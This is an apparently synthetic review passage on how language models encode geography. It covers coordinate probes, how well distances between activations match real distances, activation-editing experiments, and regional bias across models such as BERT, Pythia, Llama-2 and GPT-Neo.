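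Before training the probe, jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't identify which country they were in. The probe would presumably have located those places worst, so the reported error is somewhat lower than it would be for the full set. It is still far below the 3,077 km that Liétard and colleagues reported for BERT-large, but the two studies also used different places, amounts of training data and probes.

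Straight-line distance suits a linear probe because the distance between two of its predictions is also measured in a straight line. That distance corresponds to a real distance everywhere on the globe if the probe predicts x, y and z coordinates, but it is only a number of degrees if the probe predicts latitude and longitude.

The choice of target can greatly affect how well a linear probe does. If the places are spread evenly over the Earth and the activations contain x, y and z exactly, the best linear probe has an R² of 0.99 for latitude but only 0.56 for longitude, because no linear function of x, y and z can jump at the date line. If the activations instead contain latitude and longitude exactly, the best linear probes have an R² of 0.99 for z, 0.56 for y and 0 for x. A researcher with evenly spread places could train both kinds of probe and see which does better.

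Gurnee and Tegmark's places cluster in Europe and North America, far from the date line, so the difference would be smaller for them. A good score on the globe also doesn't mean the model itself stores one. If an activation has many regional features, a probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate can combine them into a flat atlas or a sphere about equally well, since both targets vary smoothly over most of the land.

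### Size and regional bias

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, as it did in Llama-2, but the Llama-2 models were far more accurate. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the main reason is that Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Comparisons between model families therefore can't isolate the effect of size.

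The rise with model size that Godey and colleagues found for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 also appeared in other families, including OPT, Pythia, Llama-2, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Even the smallest models contained some geographic information. Multilingual training didn't help. XLM-R did worse than comparable models, and mGPT did slightly worse than Pythia at the same size.

In the Pythia family, prediction errors fell on every continent as the models grew, but the gaps between continents did not shrink much. To compare countries, Godey and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality:

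G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2N Σ xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the mean squared error for country i, N is the number of countries, and the upper sum includes every pair in both orders. (The printed formula omits the 2, which keeps G below 1.) Zero means that the errors are equal everywhere. G rose with model size, both across countries and across continents, so Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased.

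G can rise even when the error falls for every country. If two countries have errors of 100 and 300, G is 0.25. If a larger model reduces these to 50 and 200, the gap between them narrows, but G rises to 0.30 because the error fell by a larger proportion for the better-known country.

Pythia-1B did worst in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Across model sizes, errors were larger further south, though this correlation slowly weakened as the models grew. To find a cause, Godey and colleagues counted 15 million mentions of country names in 3.5 million samples from The Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. Places in countries with more mentions had smaller errors, but the correlation was mild, and for the smallest model it wasn't significant. A place's population made no difference.

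Some of the regional gap may come from the probe. Godey and colleagues measured errors in squared degrees of latitude and longitude, so islands just east of the date line can have very large errors even if the model groups them correctly with their neighbours. Ridge regression also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average location of the training places, which probably lies well to the north. This increases errors for places in the far south, such as Chile and New Zealand. Distances between activations have neither problem, so they could help separate the model's bias from the probe's.

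### Models from 2025 and 2026

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, trained coordinate probes on 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi, Mistral and Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 series. They gave each model the phrase "The city of" followed by a name, and fitted the probes by ridge regression on the last token. R² on held-out cities was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model, and close to zero after they shuffled the labels.

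Accuracy didn't rise with model size. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and a model about fifty times larger scored 0.53 and 0.43. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because Wu and colleagues had only 45 cities. Each of their probes trained on 36 cities, while Gurnee and Tegmark's trained on more than 31,000 places, and each activation has a thousand entries or more. With so little training data, the probe limits the score more than the model does. Even a small model was probably also trained on a lot of text about Paris and Tokyo. The protocol also lists RSA against great-circle distance, which would have been useful here, but the table of results for the 17 models gives only the coordinate scores.

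Work on newer models has mostly been on different questions. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations within Los Angeles and London, and compared the results with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before further training, two of the three models did worse than a description picked at random from other listings, and the third did only slightly better. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models know little about the geography of these cities, which fits the low scores for New York. Their probes examine how the models organize locations after further training on the listings, so they provide little evidence about what ordinary training on text produces.

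*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained ridge probes on models that process images, including Qwen2.5-VL. Across all the models tested, about 40% of the entries were enough to get close to the best score. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, the most heavily weighted 10% were enough to reach 90% of the best score. Location is therefore fairly concentrated in those models, and distances over all the entries would include a lot of unrelated variation. The inputs were images, so the result may not carry over to place names.

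No published study appears to have repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's full test, which used tens of thousands of place names and held out whole countries, on a language model released in 2026.

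## Country distances in DeBERTa and GPT-Neo

Chen and colleagues applied both kinds of test to DeBERTa-v2, which reads text in both directions, as BERT does, and GPT-Neo, which reads from left to right. The models have 1.5 and 1.3 billion parameters respectively, far fewer than the Llama-2 models whose coordinate probes prompted the study. Chen and colleagues also edited activations to test whether the location a probe can read affects a model's output.

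### One τ per country

They took the 100 countries with the most entries in a public list of world cities. Each city name included its administrative district, to distinguish London, Ontario, from London, England. They put the names into the prompt "The latitude and longitude of ... is" and averaged the activations over all tokens. A country's location was the average latitude and longitude of its cities. They took its activation from layer 16 of DeBERTa and layer 24 of GPT-Neo, presumably also averaging over its cities.

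They measured the distance between two countries' activations in three ways and compared each with the distance on the Earth. They computed one Kendall's τ for each country instead of correlating the two whole tables. For the United States, for example, τ compares the other countries' ranking by distance on the Earth with their ranking by distance in the model. They averaged τ over the 100 countries.

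| Distance between activations | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between the vectors' entries | 0.202 |
| Cosine | 0.207 |
| Scaled Euclidean | 0.213 |

A ranking of 99 countries involves 4,851 pairwise comparisons, such as whether Canada or Iran is closer to the United States. A τ of 0.2 means that the two rankings agree on 60% of these comparisons, or about 2,911, compared with 50% for guessing.

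Continent labels alone could score higher than that. For example, there might be five continents with 20 countries each, where every country is closer to all the others on its continent than to any country elsewhere. For each country, a model that encoded only the continent would rank the 19 others on the same continent ahead of the 80 elsewhere. That gives 1,520 correct comparisons out of 4,851, and the rest are ties, so τ is 0.31. Real continents are less regular, but 0.2 is still a weak match.

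Only 5 of 20 countries had a τ significant at the 5% level, which is hard to reconcile with averages over 100 countries. With 99 unrelated distances, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.07 by chance, so the significance threshold would be roughly 0.13 and a typical country would easily exceed it. With only 20 countries in the table, the threshold would be about 0.33, so Chen and colleagues probably ran the significance tests on a smaller table. With either table, testing individual countries does not test the average, which would require shuffling the country labels.

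The paper's introduction describes a "high correlation" between distances for city names in DeBERTa and distances on the Earth. The results section compares countries, shows distance tables only for GPT-Neo, and calls the findings "not highly robust or conclusive", which fits the numbers better.

### How the prompt and the averaging affect the score

In GPT-Neo, the activations for the opening words "The latitude and longitude of" are the same for every city because they come before the name. Including them in the average dilutes the part that differs between cities and makes the result depend on the length of the name. If the five opening words are one token each, they make up 5/8 of the average for a two-token name but only 5/12 for a six-token name. Two neighbouring cities could therefore have averages that are far apart just because one has a longer name.

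Chen and colleagues also added filler tokens to make all prompts the same length, but they don't say whether they excluded these tokens from the average. If they included them, the averages for shorter names would contain more filler, and distance would again depend on name length. The problem is probably smaller in DeBERTa, where the representations of even the opening words can reflect the city that follows.

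Retraining could adjust Gurnee and Tegmark's probes to a prompt that asks for coordinates, but raw distances have no fitted parameters to adjust. Determining whether this prompt raises or lowers τ therefore requires a comparison with the bare names.

Averaging cities into countries removes the peculiarities of single cities, which should help the score. It keeps whatever a country's cities have in common, including language and spelling. The names were in their original spelling, such as "São Paulo", so Brazil and Portugal could be close in the model for reasons unrelated to distance. One average point is also a poor location for a large country. Russia and Finland share a border, but the average positions of their cities are far apart. Since each country has only one activation, τ can't measure ordering within countries.

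The choice of distance measure hardly affected the score. Extreme entries are therefore unlikely to be the main reason it was low, since a few of them can dominate a cosine but have little influence on a rank correlation.

### Probes with an error in kilometres

The coordinate probes used individual cities, not country averages. Chen and colleagues trained one on each layer, holding out a tenth of the cities at a time. The linear probes' error on held-out cities fell through the early layers and levelled off around layer 12. On a map of the predictions for DeBERTa, cities in the United States, Britain, China and Japan were in roughly the right parts of the world, but China and Japan were too close together.

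They trained the probes with either squared error in degrees or a loss they call GeoDist, which is the great-circle distance between a city's predicted and true locations, calculated with the haversine formula. Unlike squared error, GeoDist accounts for the fact that a degree of longitude gets shorter towards the poles.

GeoDist also removes the jump at the date line, as jacob_drori's three-dimensional coordinates do. Apia in Samoa has a longitude of about −172. If a probe predicts 188, which is the same meridian, the squared error is 129,600 but the great-circle error is zero. With GeoDist, a linear probe can therefore place Apia just beyond Fiji.

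GeoDist compares each city only with its own true location, not with other cities, so it doesn't make the regression a distance probe, despite its name.

The map from GPT-Neo looked much better with GeoDist than with squared error. With GeoDist, cities gathered in the right countries, and the outlines of the United States and China were faintly visible. With squared error, the countries were shapeless clusters, and China and Japan overlapped. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes the geometry of the Earth as well as latitude and longitude values.

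Part of the improvement may simply come from GeoDist not squaring the error. Suppose the activation leaves a 70% chance that a city is at kilometre 0 and a 30% chance that it is at kilometre 100. Predicting kilometre 30 minimises the expected squared error, even though the city can't be there, while predicting kilometre 0 minimises the expected distance. Squared error therefore blurs countries together whenever the probe is uncertain, even on a flat map. Training with unsquared error in degrees would separate the two explanations.

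Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones in both models, and the gain was larger in GPT-Neo. Most of the gain came from adding the first few units per layer, and going beyond three layers made almost no difference. Gurnee and Tegmark had found only small gains in Llama-2, so these smaller models may represent location less linearly. Mean pooling may also make location harder to read linearly.

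The probe results don't contradict the low τ, since a probe can use only the location information in the activations. But good probe results are also easier to achieve than they appear, because the names include districts. A probe tested on London, Ontario, was probably trained on other cities with "Ontario" in their names. Holding out whole districts or countries would have prevented this.

### Editing a city's location

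Marcus, in *muddles about models*, raises an objection that applies to all such probes: being able to approximate a feature like location doesn't mean that a model can use it reliably for inference. An example is whether a model can work out if Newark is off the coast of the United States. To test for use, Chen and colleagues changed the activations themselves. They calculated how the probe's error L would respond to a small change in an activation h, and then repeatedly moved h in the direction that reduces the error:

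h → h − η ∂L/∂h

where η sets the size of the step. (Their printed formula leaves it out.)

For example, take an activation of (2, 10) and a probe that outputs the first number as the position. If the true position is 3 and η is 0.1, gradient steps on the squared error move the activation to (2.2, 10), then to (2.36, 10), and on towards (3, 10). The second number never changes, because the probe doesn't use it. Reversing the sign of the update moves the activation away from the true position.

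The first test used a classifier that Chen and colleagues had trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last-layer activations. Its accuracy rose steadily as they moved the activations towards the true locations and fell as they moved them away, while random changes had no effect. The correct country's score, or logit, rose by 0.122 on average. If the other logits stayed the same, the correct country's probability relative to any other country's would rise by 13%. In DeBERTa, edits based on GeoDist raised accuracy by 0.025 more than edits based on squared error.

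The researchers also moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The logits for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer. This pattern is more informative than the gain in accuracy, because moving a city towards its true location supplies part of the right answer. But the same pattern would appear if the probe's directions distinguished only South America from East Asia. A classifier trained by the researchers can also pick up information that GPT-Neo does not use.

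### Next-word prediction

The second test used GPT-Neo's own output. Chen and colleagues gave the model a city and district followed by "is located in the country of", edited the representation of the name's last token at layer 12, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They made 80 steps in each direction.

| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
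| Correct country among the top five words | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
| Logit of the correct country | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Moving towards the true location corrected about 18 predictions in 10,000. Moving away reduced both accuracies almost to zero. The small gains were highly significant over 100 repetitions with different random seeds, but this shows only their consistency, since any tiny change becomes significant if it recurs often enough.

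Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so better location information couldn't help much, while removing it was very harmful. But the two edits may also differ greatly in size. In the example above, each step towards the true position reduces the error by 20%, so the activation soon stops moving, while each step away increases the error by 20%, making it more than two million times as large after 80 steps. A model may fail on an activation moved that far in any direction. With GeoDist the error can't exceed half the Earth's circumference, but Chen and colleagues don't say which loss they used here.

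In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common methods of editing activations push them outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also trigger computations that the model doesn't normally perform.

Chen and colleagues report results for random edits for the classifier but not for next-word prediction. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the collapse is due to the size of the edit alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this control for directions that encode the language of a text. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one being tested.

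An edit may also change more than location. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used separately trained probes to test edits to grammatical number in BERT. It found a trade-off between changing the target property completely and leaving other properties alone. Its gradient-based edits could also move each entry only up to a fixed limit. Similar checks could show whether moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires also makes its activation more like that of a Spanish-speaking city.

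Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited activations in Llama-2-13B by varying amounts along directions that predicted the model's own answers. When they then asked for a place's longitude, the size of the edit correlated with the stated longitude at 0.55, compared with 0.84 for people's birth years. The edits also had large side effects on other properties. Across all the properties they tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. Part of the effect may be that the edits make the model state larger numbers in general.

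The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests directly for side effects, using 3,552 cities and attributes that include latitude, longitude, country and language. It replaces part of one city's activation with the same part of another's. If the part for continent is copied from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still report that people there speak French. Each part comes from a real activation, which limits the problem of extreme values, but the combination may still be unnatural. A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), keeps the tests for country, continent and language but not those for coordinates.

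### Using a location without using a distance

The next-word test is some evidence that GPT-Neo uses the directions the probe reads, although the missing control makes it unclear how strong that evidence is. It isn't evidence that the model uses distances between cities, because each prompt contained only one city and there was no second city's activation to compare it with. The model could find the country by associating a region of its activation space with "Japan", without calculating how far Tokyo is from anywhere else.

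Moving Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires changes both its position and its distances to other cities. To separate the two effects, a researcher could ask the model which of two cities is closer to a third, then shift all three activations by the same small amount along the probe's directions. This would change their positions but not the distances between them. If the model uses those distances, its answer should stay the same after the joint shift and change when only one city's activation moves far enough.

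The closest published experiment, by De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), edits words for distance rather than cities. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, they gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about 249 British towns. Each prompt put the town a stated distance, between five and a thousand miles, from "the city of". They then inserted activations from a prompt that used the word "near" instead.

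Replacing the early-layer activation at the end of the number moved the predicted next words strongly towards those for "near". The effect was greatest for distances of several hundred miles and weaker for exactly a hundred or a thousand. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest that the model responds to the size of the stated distance, but the experiment didn't check whether the cities the model named were that far away.

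## Regional differences in how well model distances fit the map

Chen and colleagues averaged their τ over 100 countries. An average of 0.2 could mean a weak match everywhere, or a good match in some parts of the world and none in others. In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) measured the match separately for each continent and found it was best in Europe or Asia in every model they tested. They attribute the regional differences to training text that covers the world unevenly.

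### Four indicators

The study, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, covers ten models. Five learn by filling in hidden words: BERT (110 million parameters), RoBERTa (125 million), multilingual BERT (168 million), XLM-RoBERTa (279 million) and GeoLM, which was trained further on sentences about neighbouring places generated from OpenStreetMap. Four are GPT-type models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and two versions of Mistral-7B. For the tenth, from OpenAI, the researchers put questions to GPT-3.5 but took vectors from the embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 ("Ada"), because GPT-3.5's vectors aren't public.

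They defined four indicators:

1. **Coverage** is the share of a continent's cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants whose English names are single entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. It stands in for coverage in the training text, since tokenizers tend to keep frequent words whole.
2. **Country knowledge** is the share of capitals, or of cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, for which the model names the right country.
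3. **Distance fit** is the R² of a linear regression between great-circle distance and the cosine distance between the cities' vectors, which they call semantic distance (D_sem), over all pairs of a continent's 50 most populous cities.
4. **The geographical distortion index** is GDI = (1 + D_sem) / (1 + D_geo), where D_geo is the great-circle distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Decoupes and colleagues average it over the distances from each country's three largest cities to the other cities. A value above 1 is meant to show that a place is too far away in the model, and a value below 1 that it is too close.

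Fifty cities form 1,225 pairs. The regression has only one predictor, so its R² is the square of Pearson's r.

### The fit by continent

| Model | Europe | Asia | North America | South America | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| GeoLM | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
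| RoBERTa | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Ada | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

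The highest R², Ada's 0.38 for Asia, corresponds to an r of 0.62. R² values of 0.05 to 0.10, typical of the Llama and Mistral models outside Europe and Asia, correspond to an r of about 0.2 to 0.3. If both distances followed a normal distribution, Chen and colleagues' τ of 0.2 would correspond to an R² of about 0.10, so the two studies agree fairly well.

Model size explains little here, since BERT fits Europe better than any of the Llama and Mistral models, which are more than sixty times larger. Ada may do well because, unlike the other models, it was built for comparing texts by the cosine of their vectors. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* projected place-name vectors from a later embedding model, text-embedding-004, onto directions defined by two pairs of seed examples and found correlations of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. These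 vectors also contain clear geographic information, then, but the correlations don't show whether the distances between them fit the map.

Anisotropy in its simplest form, a shift shared by all vectors, can't explain the low values of r. As shown earlier, such a shift multiplies every cosine distance by the same factor k, which leaves r unchanged. A few vector entries with very large variance could still lower r.

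The distribution of languages and countries within each continent is a more likely influence. Language follows location closely in Europe, but much less so in South America, where Spanish is spoken from Venezuela to Argentina. Many of Asia's largest cities are in China or India, so a model that encoded only each city's country would get many of the long distances right. Barenholtz removed the directions spanned by country names from static word vectors and found that those directions carry part of the geographic signal.

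Decoupes and colleagues argue against this kind of explanation because distances fit comparatively well in both Europe, which has many small countries, and North America, which has a few large ones. But North America hardly stands out, since its R² is within 0.03 of South America's in eight of the ten models. Computing R² within each country would show how much of the advantage of Europe and Asia comes from country labels.

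### Coverage and distance fit

If uneven training text caused the gaps, distances should fit better where coverage is higher. The two BERT models allow a rough check.

| Continent | BERT: coverage | BERT: R² | Multilingual BERT: coverage | Multilingual BERT: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 22.9% | 0.25 | 36.1% | 0.14 |
| Asia | 4.5% | 0.09 | 6.2% | 0.02 |
| North America | 33.8% | 0.08 | 30.1% | 0.01 |
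| South America | 4.8% | 0.07 | 13.0% | 0.01 |
| Africa | 5.0% | 0.07 | 10.8% | 0.03 |
| Oceania | 60.0% | 0.03 | 50.0% | 0.00 |

Oceania has by far the highest coverage and the worst fit. Asia has the lowest coverage and, in BERT, the second-best fit.

Decoupes and colleagues suggest that cities mentioned very often end up in the centre of the semantic space, close to everything, while rarely mentioned cities end up isolated. Either effect would weaken the correlation with real distance. They may be right, but the explanation is hard to test because both high and low coverage could produce a poor fit.

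Multilingual BERT has higher coverage than BERT on four continents, but its distances fit the map worse on all six. This doesn't rule out an effect of coverage, because the models also differ in other ways, such as multilingual BERT having to represent 102 languages.

The coverage figures for most of the other models are close to zero, and Decoupes and colleagues consider the indicator useless for GPT-type models. Part of the problem may be how they looked up the names. GeoLM's vocabulary is nearly as large as BERT's but appears to contain only 0.7% of European cities, compared with 22.9% for BERT. Unlike BERT, GeoLM distinguishes capital letters from lower-case ones, so a search for lower-case names would find "bath" in its vocabulary but miss "London". The researchers noticed that most of the names they found were spelled like common words, such as Bath.

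GeoLM provides better evidence that training text matters. It is based on BERT and was further trained on sentences about neighbouring places. Its R² was 0.32 in Asia, compared with BERT's 0.09, but 0.03 in South America, compared with BERT's 0.07. The low South American result may partly be because OpenStreetMap is also less complete in countries that are underrepresented in other sources.

### Split names and shared names

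A city's name can also make its vector misleading. When a name isn't in the vocabulary, Decoupes and colleagues average the vectors of its fragments without adjusting for the number of fragments.

To see what averaging does, write each token's vector as m + x, where m is common to all tokens and the x's have length s and are at right angles to m and to each other. Averaging n tokens leaves m unchanged but reduces the squared length of the other part to s²/n. For two names with p and q tokens,

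cos = |m|² / √((|m|² + s²/p)(|m|² + s²/q))

If m has length s, the cosine distance is 0.50 between two whole names, 0.37 between a whole name and a name split into four pieces, and 0.20 between two names each split into four pieces. These differences are unrelated to location, so they add noise to the regression wherever whole and split names are mixed.

In this simple model, splitting names into tokens brings them closer together. But BERT places the cities of Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mauritania farthest from the world's other large cities, so averaging alone can't explain their isolation. Splitting might isolate them in another way, because the vector for "Paris" can contain whatever city names have in common, while the vector for a fragment such as the "dou" in "Ouagadougou" may not. Researchers could separate these effects from geography by comparing only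 names with the same number of tokens, or by including token counts in the regression.

Ambiguous names can also distort the distances. There is a Perth in both Scotland and Australia, and a Valencia in both Spain and Venezuela. If a model gives "Perth" a vector somewhere between the two places, its distance to Sydney will be too large, even if the model has accurate information about both cities. This would mainly affect former colonies, where settlers reused European names, and could lower the fit in Oceania and the Americas even if the training text covered them well.

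Decoupes and colleagues found that models often assigned North American cities to European countries that have cities with the same names. The United States had the most cities with duplicated names, followed by China. The researchers didn't repeat the distance analysis without these cities, so it is unknown how much the shared names affected its results.

Token splitting and ambiguity may explain part of the regional gap, but bias could also contribute. A name may be split because it is rare in the training text, so controlling for token count would also remove some of the effect of unequal coverage. The GeoLM result is the clearest sign that training text changes the fit, though it doesn't show how much of the gap between continents comes from training text.

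### Is Oceania really too close?

Decoupes and colleagues report that Oceania is abnormally close to the rest of the world in all eight models for which they tabulate the distortion index. However, the index's formula produces this pattern even in a model that contains no geographic information.

Suppose all pairs of cities have a semantic distance of 0.1. A European city might have an average D_geo of 0.3, while an Australian city might have 0.6 because it is far from most other cities. The index is about 0.85 (1.1/1.3) for the European city and 0.69 (1.1/1.6) for the Australian one, or 81% of the European value. In the published averages, Oceania's index is between 78% and 81% of Europe's in every model, including XLM-RoBERTa, whose semantic distances were almost unrelated to real distances in Oceania and Asia.

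The index also ranks Europe as the most distant continent in all eight models. In GeoLM, 19 of the 20 most distant countries are European, although GeoLM has the best distance fit for Europe. Comparisons between neighbouring regions are more informative because D_geo is similar for both, so the finding that Eastern Europe is more distant than Western Europe is more credible than the finding about Oceania.

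As a further check, the researchers found each city's five nearest neighbours by semantic distance and counted how many were in the same country. The shares were highest in China, Western Europe and North America. But a country with only three cities on the list can't score above 40%, while China has hundreds. The comparison by continent has the same problem, because Asia has 47% of the listed cities and Oceania 0.6%, so even randomly chosen neighbours would share a continent far more often for Asian cities than for Oceanian ones.

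Scores for naming a city's country show a different regional pattern from distance fit. BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and Llama-2 scored lowest on African cities, while Llama-3, Mistral v0.3 and GPT-3.5 scored lowest on European ones. GPT-3.5 named the right country for 81% of African cities and 71% of European ones. GeoLM never named the right country, even though its distances were comparatively accurate. Two words, "archived" and "Metacritic", made up more than 40% of its answers.

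It is also unclear whether the distortions affect practical tasks. Decoupes and colleagues looked at published scores for models that sorted about 77,000 tweets about 19 natural disasters by their relevance to crisis management. Scores averaged 0.87 for an earthquake in Ecuador and 0.85 for one in Mexico, but only 0.69 for Hurricane Dorian. The type of disaster seemed to matter more than its location. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because place references in the Ecuador tweets were mostly just the country's name, while tweets about American hurricanes often named streets and districts.

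### A map from distances that a model states

Researchers can also ask a model for distances instead of measuring them between its vectors. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, did this with LLaMA-13B, a predecessor of Llama-2, for 93 cities in the contiguous United States. For every pair of cities, they had the model complete a sentence such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is ..." The model's answers correlated with the true distances at 0.92.

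They then treated each city in turn as unknown and used MDS to place it:

1. Start the MDS program with the other 92 cities at their true coordinates and the unknown city at their average.
2. Let the program move all the points until the distances between them match the stated distances as well as possible.
3. Find the rotation, shift and scale that best return the 92 known cities to their true coordinates.
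4. Apply the same transformation to the unknown city and measure its error in kilometres.

The model's distances determine the layout, but the layout's starting point and orientation come from the true map. The researchers ran the test for the whole country and separately within each of nine census divisions.

| Source of the distances | Mean error, whole country (km) | Mean error, within divisions (km) |
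|---|---|---|
| True distances | 190 | 57 |
| Distances stated by LLaMA-13B | 347 | 177 |
| How often the model continued "... is near" with the other city | 751 | 329 |
| How often the model continued "... and" with the other city | 1,360 | 454 |
| How often the two cities share a sentence in web text | 1,237 | 426 |
| Random | 1,440 | 483 |

Across the whole country, the stated distances remove 87% of the gap between the random error and the error with true distances, but only 72% within divisions. The map is relatively less accurate at short range, where a city's general location isn't enough to estimate distances.

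Even the true distances give an error of 190 km, which Bhandari and colleagues call the minimum attainable. Much of this error probably comes from the third step, which uses a single scale factor to convert kilometres into degrees. In the middle of the United States, a degree of latitude is about 111 km and a degree of longitude about 86 km. The country is wider than it is tall, so the best single factor is close to the correct one for longitude and stretches latitude by roughly a quarter. A city five degrees north of the centre would be placed more than 100 km too far north. This may be why the stated distances placed Indianapolis more accurately than the true ones did.

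The "near" results come from 500 sampled continuations for each city. The counts had a Spearman correlation with distance of −0.33, compared with −0.12 for "and". Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the model has genuine geospatial awareness, because joint mentions in web text predicted the "near" answers no better than the "and" answers. But they counted joint mentions of any kind, so the model could still have learned from sentences that describe one city as near another.

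The prompts included state names because some city names are ambiguous. When the prompt was "Albany is near", the continuations clustered around both Albany in New York and Albany in California. With the state included, they were almost always near the right one. Including the state or country could also reduce the ambiguity in activation distances, but it would give the model a label that a researcher may want to control for.

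### Outputs and activations

A layout drawn from the distances a model states is evidence about its answers, and its activations may be arranged differently. If LLaMA-13B's training data included a web page giving the distance from Albany to Dallas, the model could state that distance correctly even if its activations for the two cities were not the right distance apart. Activations may also encode locations that the model's answers don't reflect.

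The measured error also depends on how many cities a model gives coordinates for. Bhandari and colleagues asked models for the coordinates of the same 3,527 cities that Liétard and colleagues had used. With one wording and no examples, LLaMA-13B had a mean error of 386 km, 85% lower than the best probe error for Word2Vec, but it gave usable coordinates for 31% of cities. With three examples in the prompt, it answered for 99% and the error rose to 1,634 km. With three examples, the 13B model was better than the 7B model for one wording and worse for the other.

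In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) tested both the answers and the activations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the 1,000 most populous French municipalities. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small stated coordinates most accurately, with a mean error of 87 km. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, only those further trained to follow instructions gave enough usable answers.

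The researchers fitted ridge regressions to the activations for 100 towns and tested them on the other 900. Accuracy tended to rise with model size up to 32 billion parameters. Models with 70 billion or more did no better than those with 7 or 14 billion, but the researchers had compressed the largest models to 4 bits per parameter, which reduced accuracy throughout. Prompts that asked for the town's location gave clearly better probes than the bare name, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found little or no difference.

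Some errors may arise only when the model writes its answer. Several Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign of western longitudes, which placed towns in Brittany equally far east of Greenwich. For Brest, at about 4.5° W, the error is about 660 km. An MDS map made from such answers would be badly distorted even if the model's activations encoded Brest's location correctly.

### Directions that follow the state or country

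In 1978 the psychologists Stevens and Coupe found that most people in San Diego thought Reno was to the northeast. Reno is to the northwest, but Nevada is mostly east of California. Stevens and Coupe concluded that people remember where the states are and infer the positions of cities from them. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B for the same error in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024).

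They wrote fourteen questions of the form "What is the intercardinal direction from [City 1] to [City 2]?" and asked each model each question ten times. For seven of the questions, the positions of the states, countries or continents could suggest a wrong answer. The table gives the number of correct answers to these seven.

| From – to | Correct | Most common wrong answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
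|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington – Philadelphia | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| San Diego – Reno | Northwest | Northeast | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memphis – Milwaukee | Northeast | Northwest | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tijuana – San Antonio | Southeast | Northeast | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Portland – Toronto | Southeast | Northeast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monaco – Chicago | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome – Philadelphia | Southwest | Northwest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

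On these questions GPT-3.5 was right 16% of the time, GPT-4 33% and Llama-2 7%. On the other seven, all three scored between 86% and 89%. (The published overall scores of 47%, 55% and 45% are slightly too low. They divide the correct answers by 150, but each model gave only 140 answers. The correct figures are 51%, 59% and 48%.)

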